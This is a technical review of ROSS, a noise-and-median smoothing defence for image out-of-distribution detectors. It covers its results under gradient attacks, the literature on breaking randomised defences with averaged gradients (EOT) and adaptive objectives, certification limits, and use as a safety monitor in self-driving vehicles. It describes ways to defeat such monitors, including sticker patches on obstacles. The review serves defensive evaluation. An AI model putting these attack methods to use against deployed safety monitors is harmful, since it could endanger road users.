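| Noise level | Unaltered | OOD raised at 2/255 | OOD raised at 4/255 | OOD raised at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 77.65 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
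| 0.05 | 89.55 | 79.34 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.71 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

More noise always lowered AUROC on unaltered images. Under attack, AUROC rose and then fell as noise increased. The best noise level increased with the attack budget, from 0.05 at 2/255 to 0.1 at 4/255 and 8/255.

A little noise is not enough. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, for example, smoothing would give no protection. The noise would raise the score of some copies and lower that of others, leaving the median roughly where it was, but an attack would shift every copy's score, and therefore the median, by the same amount.

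Median smoothing works on real networks because their gradients vary with the input, so a perturbation tuned to one image has less effect on noisy copies far from that image. If the noise is weak, the copies stay close to the image, and their gradients largely match those the attacker used. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.025 is about 6 brightness steps, less than the 8 steps that the largest attack allows. At 0.1, the noise is about 26 steps, and the same perturbation has much less effect on most of the copies.

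At 0.25, the noise is about 64 steps, a quarter of the full range, and hides much of what the image shows. At this level, the detector was only slightly better than guessing even without an attack. Its AUROC fell by only 8 points under attack at 8/255, compared with 72 points at the lowest noise level, but it was already low. An operator who looked only at how much an attack changes AUROC would wrongly choose the noisiest setting.

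A larger perturbation covers more distance and takes more noise to disrupt, so the best noise level rises with the budget. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how strong an attack to prepare for. With a noise level of 0.05 instead of 0.1, ROSS scores almost 5 AUROC points higher on unaltered images and about the same against attacks at 2/255, but more than 10 points lower against a score-raising attack at 8/255.

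The number of noisy copies matters much less. Under a score-raising attack at 8/255, AUROC stayed between 54.3% and 54.8% for every number of copies from 5 to 100. The median of five copies is imprecise for any single image, but the errors go in both directions and largely cancel over thousands of comparisons.

### The cost on unaltered images

Stoica and colleagues describe the performance loss on unaltered images at a noise level of 0.1 as minimal, but they compare it with lower noise levels, not with the original unsmoothed detectors. Chen and colleagues tested the unsmoothed detectors on the same pre-trained OpenOOD networks and OOD datasets, so the results can be compared. The table shows average AUROC on unaltered images.

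| ID data and base score | Unsmoothed | Plain median | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 89.83 | 84.25 | 84.19 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 90.00 | 87.49 | 84.42 |
| CIFAR-10, GEN | 90.30 | 83.73 | 84.72 |
| CIFAR-100, GEN | 80.23 | 69.85 | 69.83 |
| ImageNet, GEN | 84.60 | 84.18 | 84.21 |

(The unsmoothed ImageNet figure combines the published near-OOD and far-OOD averages, weighted by the number of datasets in each.)

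With GEN on CIFAR-10, ROSS lost 5.6 points, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose by more than half, from 9.7% to 15.3%. The average false alarm rate (FPR95) changed less, rising from 41.04% to 45.77% for GEN and falling from 48.24% to 45.95% for energy.

On CIFAR-100, the loss was more than 10 points. A system that is rarely attacked would therefore make many more mistakes with ROSS than without it. But at the lowest noise level, ROSS had an AUROC of 91.15% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the unsmoothed detector's 90.30%. Light smoothing may not worsen detection when there is no attack, although it gives little protection against strong attacks.

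The unsmoothed fDBD results come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), which used fDBD as a baseline for a related detector on the same networks. The loss from smoothing varied widely between OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC fell most on SVHN, which contains house-number digits, from 92.93% to 83.87%. It fell from 93.13% to 86.41% on textures and from 92.01% to 90.19% on scenery. Digits are easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles in clear images, but noise seems to remove much of that difference from the fDBD score.

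### Where stability points the wrong way

The bonus assumes that ID images have steadier scores than OOD images. Stoica and colleagues tested this by using the MAD alone as a detector, treating a small MAD as a sign of an ID image. With GEN on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 70.45%, so the assumption held on average. The AUROC was only 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet, which means the ID images there usually had less stable scores than the OOD images.

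This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that ID scores become more sensitive to perturbation as the number of classes grows. A possible reason is that a classifier with a hundred or a thousand classes has several plausible labels for many ID images, and noise shifts probability between them. If an OOD image's probabilities are already low and evenly spread, its score has less room to fall.

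This did little harm to ROSS's results because the bonus had almost no effect. On unaltered images, ROSS's AUROC was within 0.03 points of the plain median's on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the reported figure matches a $\lambda$ of 0.01, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 lowered AUROC from 69.83% to 69.19%.

These results also cast doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Stoica and colleagues write that ROSS's gains under attack are larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and suggest that it exploits the greater instability of a network with more classes. At 8/255, the gains were larger on CIFAR-100 for three of the four base scores when the attack lowered ID scores, but smaller for all four when it raised OOD scores. The MAD also ranks unaltered CIFAR-100 images in the wrong order, so the median probably accounts for most of the improvement on that dataset.

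On unaltered images, smoothing is most promising for ImageNet, where ROSS scored only about 0.4 points below the unsmoothed detector. Larger images tolerate more noise, which probably explains most of this result. But Stoica and colleagues did not test ROSS under attack on ImageNet. A larger image also gives the attacker many more pixel values to change, so a perturbation might still work under noise that leaves the photographs recognisable.

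## Whether noise withstands an attacker who knows about it, 2018 to 2026

The attack in ROSS's main tests followed the gradient of the unsmoothed score. A better-informed attacker knows that the detector adds Gaussian noise, how much it adds, and that it takes the median of the scores. The only thing they can't know is which random numbers the detector will draw. Since 2018, researchers have tested many randomised defences for classifiers against attackers who know how the defence works, and most failed.

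### How noise misleads an attack and how averaging corrects it

PGD uses the sign of the gradient to determine whether increasing a pixel value raises or lowers the score. If the detector adds noise first, that sign can change from one draw of the noise to the next. Suppose that for one pixel value of the house number, the gradient averages 0.01 over many draws, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A gradient from a single draw then has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. An attack that relies on one draw therefore often changes pixel values in the wrong direction, which makes the defence look strong.

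The remedy is to attack the average over the noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For a score-raising attack, the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_G\left[S(x+\delta+G)\right]$$

where $G$ is the random noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of draws. With 30 draws, the sign in the example is wrong only about 3% of the time.

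*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven worked mainly by removing gradients, randomising them or making them unusable. The paper's attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and the other one partially.

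Two of the seven show how much the averaging matters. One randomly switches off some neurons, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged over ten draws reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a maximum perturbation of about 8/255. The other randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers' strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they considered an attack over more of the randomness computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

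By 2020, most developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. One of them, ME-Net, hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them before classification. A 200-step attack reduced its accuracy to 35% without averaging, and to 15% when averaging over 40 random draws at each step.

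### Five defences that failed without averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* whether EOT was necessary. They took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients and repeated the attacks with one draw per step. The table compares the number of gradients each attack computed and its success rate.

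| Defence | Gradients, averaged | Success (%) | Gradients, not averaged | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Randomly dropped neurons | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

(The discontinuous activation isn't random itself. Gao and colleagues included it because the earlier attack had averaged gradients over random points around the image.)

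An attack can work without averaging because each step uses a fresh draw of noise, and over hundreds of small steps the errors largely cancel, much as they would in an explicit average. The attack still has to run every image through the defence, not just through the undefended network.

Gao and colleagues concluded that most random defences have too little randomness to stop even a standard attack. When there was more randomness, averaging over several random draws at each step helped the attack. They tested ImageNet classifiers that had been trained on noisy images, using attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. At a noise level of 0.25, PGD without averaging did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of the images, compared with 34.8% for one with 1,000 steps and a single draw per step.

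### A toy model of what the noise does

Gao and colleagues also built a simple model in which every probability has an exact formula. Each input is a single number $x$. Inputs of one class follow a normal distribution with mean +1, and those of the other class follow one with mean −1, both with variance 1. The classifier picks the class by the sign of $x$. An attacker can shift each input by up to 0.5 towards the wrong class.

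The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1. The mean isn't zero because real defences also tend to move images away from the kind the classifier was trained on.

1. **No defence.** The classifier is right on a share $\Phi(1)$ of the inputs, or 84.1%. The attack fails only on inputs more than 0.5 from the boundary, which leaves $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%.
2. **Noise.** The noisy inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ and are centred on 2 and 0, but the boundary is still at 0. Accuracy falls to $\frac12[\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/\sqrt2)]$, or 71.1%. Under attack it is $\frac12[\Phi(-0.5/\sqrt2)+\Phi(1.5/\sqrt2)]$, or 60.9%.
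3. **Noise and refitting.** The developer retrains the classifier on noisy inputs, which moves the boundary to 1. Accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 76.0%, and $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2)$, or 63.8%, under attack.
4. **Majority vote.** The refitted classifier votes over many draws. The noise cancels out, and the classifier gives the same answers as the original one.

| Stage | Correct without attack (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Robust accuracy |
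|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 0.82 |
| Noise | 71.1 | 60.9 | 0.86 |
| Noise and refitting | 76.0 | 63.8 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 0.82 |

Robust accuracy, in the last column, is the second figure divided by the first, so it covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The noise raises robust accuracy but lowers the share of all inputs that remain correct under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. The noisy classifier gets many of the fragile inputs wrong before the attack, so they no longer count as successes for the attacker.

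Real networks showed a similar pattern. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports a CIFAR-10 test in which the noise level was 0.25 and the attack aimed for one particular class. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 1.1% of the images not already assigned to that class, but the network was only 14.7% accurate under the noise. Fine-tuning on noisy images raised the network's accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%.

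### How far this applies to a median of OOD scores

In the toy model, median smoothing would not help. If a score always rises with $x$, the median of the noisy scores is the score at the median noisy input, $x+1$, so every input keeps its rank, with or without an attack.

An image detector's score doesn't rise steadily in this way, so smoothing can flatten it. The toy model leaves out this effect, so it can't show that ROSS's gains are illusory. The shrinking denominator doesn't explain the gains either, because AUROC counts every pair of images, including those the detector ranks wrongly without an attack. But the model shows why an attack should target the smoothed output. Any lasting protection has to come from the shape of the smoothed score, not from the difficulty of finding its gradient.

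Certified smoothing instead proves how robust a classifier is. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a smoothed classifier has a certified radius whenever one class gets more than half of the votes. In the fourth stage of the toy model, the positive class gets a share $\Phi(0.8)$ of the votes for an input at $x = 0.8$, and the formula gives a radius of 0.8, which is exactly the input's distance to the boundary. The vote does not make the classifier in this example any more robust.

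The proof doesn't assume that gradients are hard to find, so it also covers an attacker who knows everything about the noise. In a summary for a wider audience, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues report finding no evidence that random pre-processing works against an attacker with full access. They name certified smoothing as the only exception.

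### The attack in ROSS's main tests

An attacker can differentiate the defence's output, because a gradient can pass through adding noise, scoring the copies and taking a median. Stoica and colleagues nevertheless describe the median and the MAD as inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks, on the grounds that computing them requires no gradients.

They also argue that attacking the unsmoothed score gives the most precise gradient. That gradient is precise for the unsmoothed score, but the attacker wants to change the smoothed score. At 8/255, a score-raising attack reduced GEN's AUROC to 3.51% without smoothing and 54.32% with ROSS, so the perturbations evidently lost much of their effect on the noisy copies. This test can't distinguish whether the smoothed score is much harder to change or the attack was optimising the wrong function.

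One result at a noise level of 0.25 suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. ROSS had an AUROC of 58.84% on unaltered images and 58.87% when the attack lowered the scores of ID images at 2/255. An attack that optimised the smoothed score would probably have reduced the AUROC at least somewhat.

An earlier defence, described in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), cleaned CIFAR-10 images with 1,500 small random updates before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Accuracy was 84.1% on unaltered images and 78.9% under a PGD attack on the classifier alone, but only 54.9% when the attack targeted the whole defence and averaged over its randomness. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. ROSS's main tests correspond to the first attack.

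### What the appeal to Gao and colleagues supports

Stoica and colleagues justify using standard PGD by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that EOT has no advantage unless the noise level is at least 0.5. ROSS uses 0.1, so by that finding standard PGD should be enough.

However, the "standard" attacks in the two papers differ. Gao and colleagues computed every gradient through the random defence and used between 200 and 40,000 steps against the five published defences. Stoica and colleagues left the noise out and used 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues raised the same concern about the discontinuous activation in the table, whose developers had used 20 to 40 steps. The developers reported accuracies of 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. A stronger attack with averaged gradients reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

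The threshold of 0.5 doesn't transfer directly to ROSS either, because it comes from networks trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. Noise changes the output of those networks relatively little, but ROSS uses ordinary networks, which are far more sensitive to it. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Gao and colleagues, an ordinary network was 23.4% accurate at a noise level of 0.12, compared with 83.6% for one trained on the noise. Even a low noise level can therefore make an ordinary network's gradients very erratic.

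Gao and colleagues think standard attacks broke the published defences because those defences had little randomness. If the noise in ROSS is also low enough to make averaging unnecessary, testing ROSS with standard PGD would be justified, but standard PGD may also be able to break it if run through the noise for long enough.

### The adaptive and black-box tests

Stoica and colleagues ran an EOT attack on ROSS, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, five samples and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower.

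An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the perturbation from the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the standard one. The EOT attack must therefore have missed perturbations that do more damage. Athalye and colleagues list a similar result, a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, as a warning sign of unusable gradients.

The median may be part of the problem, because its gradient comes only from the copy with the middle score. If the attack differentiated the median of five copies, each step used the gradient of a single noisy image, with no averaging. This is only a possible explanation, because Stoica and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the base score or which images they attacked.

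The black-box attacks did not reliably lower ROSS's performance at budgets up to 8/255. This is weak evidence of robustness because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, black-box attacks tend to do badly against randomised defences. Gao and colleagues agree that noise makes such attacks harder. An attacker with the network's weights doesn't have this difficulty.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a 2019 detector that uses stability under noise as evidence. It compares an image's logits with and without noise and rejects the image if they differ suspiciously. Its developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their own EOT attack had done little damage.

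Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective from making the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong class to making the image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacked images, and none when they also averaged the new objective over the noise (EOT). They circumvented a second detector based on similar ideas and concluded that EOT isn't enough if the attack has the wrong objective.

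This could matter for ROSS because its bonus rewards stable scores. If an attack made the features of most noisy copies of a house number match those of a truck, the house number's median score and MAD would both look like the truck's. Nobody appears to have tested ROSS against an attack with this objective.

### The missing tests

The most important missing test is a long attack on the full score with all 25 noisy copies, at each budget and in both directions. It should use enough steps and draws that adding more doesn't change the result. Another useful check is to increase the budget until the attack succeeds completely. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace every image, so AUROC should fall to zero. If AUROC levels off well above zero, the attack is failing for some reason other than the detector's robustness.

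Stoica and colleagues also never attacked ID and OOD images at the same time, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did with other detectors. A rough estimate is possible. If the scores on both sides are bell-shaped and the attacks shift them without changing their spread, the losses add up on the inverse-normal scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{both}}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) - \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

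Here each $A$ is an AUROC. The formula is surprisingly accurate for the earlier defences. It predicts 68.8% for ATD, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 69.3%, and 31.3% for ALOE, where they measured 28.7%. The table shows the formula applied to ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, where the clean AUROC is 84.72%.

| Budget | ID lowered (%) | OOD raised (%) | Both, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.75 | 78.78 | 72 |
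| 4/255 | 71.95 | 71.62 | 55 |
| 8/255 | 56.85 | 54.32 | 23 |

On this estimate, ROSS would perform close to chance at 4/255 and well below chance at 8/255. The one-sided figures come from the attack on the unsmoothed score, so a stronger attack would lower the estimates further.

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a test of ROSS. Stoica and colleagues call it a "first-line defence" and accept that stronger attacks may require adversarially trained detectors.

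### What the median lemma can certify

The median lemma could in principle show whether noise withstands an attacker who knows about it, without running any attack, because its bounds hold for every perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ size. The lemma applies to ROSS's decisions at the usual threshold, where they match the plain median's. The calculation below assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the noise level of 0.1 is on the same scale.

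At 2/255, a perturbation can be 4.3 times the noise level, so the upper bound on the median is the 99.9993rd percentile of the noisy scores, which only about seven in a million noisy copies exceed. The detector needs about 430,000 copies to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, and about a million to have a 99.9% chance. Stoica and colleagues report a speed of 11.4 milliseconds for 25 copies, at which a million copies would take more than seven minutes per image.

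Even then, the certificate would be useful only if almost none of those copies scored above the threshold. At 8/255, the ratio is 17, and the number of copies needed has 68 digits.

With 25 copies, the best available upper bound is the highest of the 25 scores. It lies above the 88.7th percentile with 95% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.887)$ is 1.21, so the largest certifiable radius is 0.12. Changing every pixel value by little more than half a brightness step exceeds this radius. The evidence for ROSS's robustness at 2/255 and above is therefore entirely empirical and depends on how good the attacks were.

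Stoica and colleagues don't state the scale on which the noise is measured. Many CIFAR-10 classifiers normalise the pixel values, dividing them by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If ROSS adds its noise after this step, a level of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.025 on the original scale, or 6 brightness steps instead of 26, and the certifiable radius would shrink to about 0.03.

There is some reason to suspect that the noise is on the normalised scale. ROSS keeps a clean AUROC of 84.72% at a noise level of 0.1, which would be surprising if similar noise leaves an ordinary classifier only 23.4% accurate, although the networks and tasks differ. The attack budgets may be on the normalised scale too. At 2/255, undefended MSP still had an AUROC of 57.81% in the ROSS tests, whereas Meinke and colleagues reduced an ordinary classifier's AUROC to 0.7% at about 2.5/255, with CIFAR-100 as the only OOD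 data. If both the noise and the budgets are on the normalised scale, their ratio and the number of copies needed stay the same, but all the attacks on ROSS were about a quarter of their stated size.

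## What smoothing leaves open when a detector guards an automated system

In a self-driving delivery vehicle, for example, a network identifies the objects in each camera image, and a monitor computes an OOD score for the same image. If the score is below the threshold, the vehicle switches to a fallback, a simple and supposedly safe action such as stopping at the roadside.

If an overturned trailer blocks the road and the network has never seen one, the score should be low and the vehicle should stop. A score-raising attack makes the trailer look familiar, so the monitor accepts whatever label the network assigns to it, and the vehicle may drive on. The vehicle can also be made to stop needlessly by a score-lowering attack, which makes an ordinary street look unfamiliar. Such a stop can cause a crash on a fast road, and an operator who sees many of them may switch the monitor off.

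### From FPR95 to alarms

Suppose the monitor scores 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, and the threshold catches 95 of those. If FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class, as the ROSS results suggest, it is the share of the other 9,900 images that cause false alarms. The table applies the CIFAR-10 rates for GEN to this case.

| Score and condition | FPR95 (%) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
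|---|---|---|---|
| GEN, no attack | 41.04 | 4,063 | 2.3 |
| ROSS with GEN, no attack | 45.77 | 4,531 | 2.1 |
| GEN, OOD scores raised at 8/255 | 99.99 | 9,899 | 1.0 |
| ROSS with GEN, OOD scores raised at 8/255 | 88.08 | 8,720 | 1.1 |

At ten images per second, 10,000 images cover about 17 minutes. The monitor would signal a stop in almost half of them without any attack. Smoothing causes only a small share of these false alarms, since the unsmoothed score produces nearly as many.

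This threshold would be impractical for a vehicle. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests monitors for driving systems, sets their thresholds to target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. At 5%, the detector would raise 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID images, and an attack on the OOD images would cause missed hazards instead of extra alarms.

Stoica and colleagues don't report how many OOD images ROSS catches at such a threshold. A rough estimate is possible from AUROC if the ID and OOD scores are both bell-shaped with the same spread. ROSS with GEN would then catch about 42 of the 100 OOD images without an attack, and about 7 under the score-raising attack at 8/255. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch about 19 and 2. (The same assumption predicts an FPR95 of 58% without an attack, compared with the reported 46%, so these estimates could be off by ten points or more.)

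The vehicle could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping. It would then ignore isolated false alarms. But consecutive images are similar, so an unusual but harmless truck ahead might trigger an alarm in every one. Waiting also delays the stop when the hazard is real.

### Why the rates don't transfer to a vehicle

The false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate depends heavily on which OOD images are in the test. With ImageNet as the ID data, the FPR95 of ROSS with GEN was 29.61% against iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and 76.89% against SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset. In the example above, those rates would produce about 2,900 and 7,600 false alarms. Neither dataset includes overturned trailers, so the rate in a test on them could be different.

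An operator can measure a detector's false alarm rate on their own ID images, but the detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has a representative sample of everything the vehicle might meet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers can compare detectors on datasets but can't get an absolute figure for how well a detector recognises inputs outside its intended use.

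Simpler checks can have such a figure. The same paper gives the example of a system meant only for use in Germany. If half of all cases outside the intended use involve driving abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of the total. No similar calculation is available for an energy score.

The task also differs, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers assign one label to a whole image, while a vehicle has to find many objects in each one. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors a network that detects objects in laser-scanner data, points out that a missed object may leave no detection at all, and so no confidence score to check.

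### Changes that small noise does not cover

Many harmless-looking changes to an image are much larger than 8/255 per pixel value, a convenient limit for defining an attack. Suppose a 32 × 32 RGB image is black on the left half and white on the right. Moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range, so the change has an $\ell_2$ size of 9.8. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of only 1.74, so a certificate that covers the attack may not cover the shift.

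Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, tested detectors against changes of this kind. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and searched for the version of each OOD image that a detector found most familiar. The search could alter the image in one of two ways:

- **Affine changes** rotate, move, resize or slant the image.
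- **Colour changes** adjust its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

In a third test, a network trained on the OOD dataset generated new images of the same kind. The search varied the 64 numbers that control this network's output.

The method tries random changes to these settings, usually keeps those that make the image look more familiar, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Each search took 2,000 steps and needed only the detector's score, not its weights. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues ran a gradient-free pixel attack with a budget of 0.01. The table shows AUROC in per cent with SVHN digits as the OOD data.

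| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Affine | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

ACET and GOOD train detectors to be robust to small pixel changes, and both did better than outlier exposure under the pixel attack. Under affine changes, ACET had no advantage over outlier exposure and GOOD did much worse. When the OOD data were photographs of faces, ACET scored 59.3% under affine changes and GOOD scored 58.0%, compared with 67.8% for outlier exposure.

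CSI, which combines several scores from features learned without labels, had the opposite pattern. It resisted affine and colour changes but not the pixel attack. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it resisted those changes because it uses similar transformations during training. ATOM handled both pixel and affine changes well but did badly on generated digits. Because robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another, developers have to test each kind separately.

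Stoica and colleagues leave semantic changes and real-world corruptions to future work, so there are no results for ROSS on either. Its noise is unlikely to help much against a rotation, because every noisy copy shows the same rotated object. In principle, a detector could also take the median over randomly rotated copies, but it would need a different set of copies for every other kind of change.

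Patches pose a similar problem, because an attacker with a printed sticker can change a small area as much as they like. A sticker that covers an 8 × 8 area of a CIFAR-10 image can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to 13.9, and noise at a level of 0.1 hardly disturbs a high-contrast pattern. For a vehicle, this may be a more realistic threat than PGD, because the attacker only has to put a sticker on the trailer. To change every pixel by a few brightness steps, an attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the network, and someone with that much access might have easier ways to cause harm.

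### Weather, and what the monitor should do about it

Weather can change the images a system receives without any attacker, and it isn't obvious whether a monitor should flag those changes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when the images were twice as bright, and to 55.2% when they were three times as bright. A monitor that flagged every image at double brightness would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

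Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off for a network that finds the runway in synthetic images of aircraft landings. The network made errors on 20.2% of the ordinary test images and 29.3% of those with the heaviest fog. A monitor that checked image properties such as brightness and the number of edges rejected 94.7% of the foggy images. It caught nearly all the errors, but its false alarms, where the network had been right, made up two thirds of the foggy images. A monitor based on the network's outputs rejected only 17% of the foggy images but missed almost three quarters of the errors.

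### When a familiar score comes with a wrong answer

Smoothing can make a score steadier, but it doesn't change what the score measures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors measure something other than whether an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores such as MSP measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose.

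An out-of-distribution input can have features similar to those of the training classes, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate those classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

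Logit-based scores can reject ID images and accept OOD ones. An ImageNet photograph that shows several objects may have several correct labels, so the classifier is unsure about it even though it is ID. The AUROC for separating these photographs from OOD ones was only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about an OOD image. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images.

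OOD detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled ID and OOD features to estimate the best result any detector could get from them. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard near-OOD dataset. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse because they have no advance information about which features matter.

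If this is right, smoothing can't fix such errors. A dog that the classifier labels as a cat may well score high on most of its noisy copies, so its median is high too. If the scores are also steady, ROSS adds a bonus.

One reply is that some failures come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a near-OOD benchmark counted one of the classifier's training classes as OOD. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and also finds a gap between ordinary detectors and ones that have seen labelled OOD data.

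The argument gives reason to doubt that a better or steadier score will eventually detect every unfamiliar input, but it doesn't make existing detectors useless. Li and colleagues accept that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is far better than guessing.

Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch every classifier error, because classifiers also make mistakes on in-distribution (ID) images. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector using the true ID and OOD labels. In most of their tests, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, even when every OOD image belonged to a new class.

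An OOD detector would miss a much larger share of the errors where OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the 9,900 ID images in the earlier example and necessarily wrong about the 100 OOD images, whose classes aren't among its labels. It makes 595 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches only the 100 on OOD images, or 17%. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors on whether they catch the network's errors.

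An attacker can exploit the same weakness. ROSS smooths the OOD score, but the vehicle still acts on the label that the unprotected classifier gives the original image. An attack that changes only the label, as in the earlier example of a truck labelled as a ship, would get past even a perfectly robust OOD detector.

ROSS already runs the classifier on 25 noisy copies, so a majority vote over their labels would add almost no computation. But ordinary classifiers lose accuracy on noisy images, so the vote might protect the label against some attacks and make it less accurate the rest of the time. Stoica and colleagues don't test such a vote.

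### Running time

Stoica and colleagues timed ROSS with MSP on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a consumer graphics card. The base score took about 9.6 milliseconds per image and ROSS about 11.43, an increase of 19%. The increase is small because the card processed all 25 noisy copies in one batch, and a single 32 × 32 image leaves most of the card idle.

A vehicle's computer may have no idle capacity, because it also runs the main perception network and plans the route. Its images are also larger. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so even one copy may keep the processor busy. In the worst case, the copies run one after another, and 25 copies at 9.6 milliseconds each take 240 milliseconds. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels 4 metres in that time.

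*SENTIL* (2026) tested a different kind of monitor in a real vehicle, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and inexpensive computer. The monitor checked 60 logical rules about the vehicle's behaviour 85 times per second, so each round had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds. It met every deadline in two hours of driving. ROSS would only just meet the same deadline on the graphics card, leaving no time for anything else.

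Using five noisy copies instead of 25 hardly changed AUROC under attack, but it would make individual decisions less reliable. If 40% of all possible noisy copies of an image score below the threshold, the true median is above it and the detector should accept the image. With 25 copies, the detector flags the image by chance about 15% of the time, and with five, about 32%. A parked vehicle facing an unchanged scene could therefore get an alarm in one frame and none in the next.

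### Recalibration

Stoica and colleagues say an operator needs to recalculate ROSS's cut-off, $S_{95}$, only if the ID task changes significantly, for example after a severe domain shift. That may be too optimistic for a vehicle, because its camera also operates at night, in rain and with a dirty lens.

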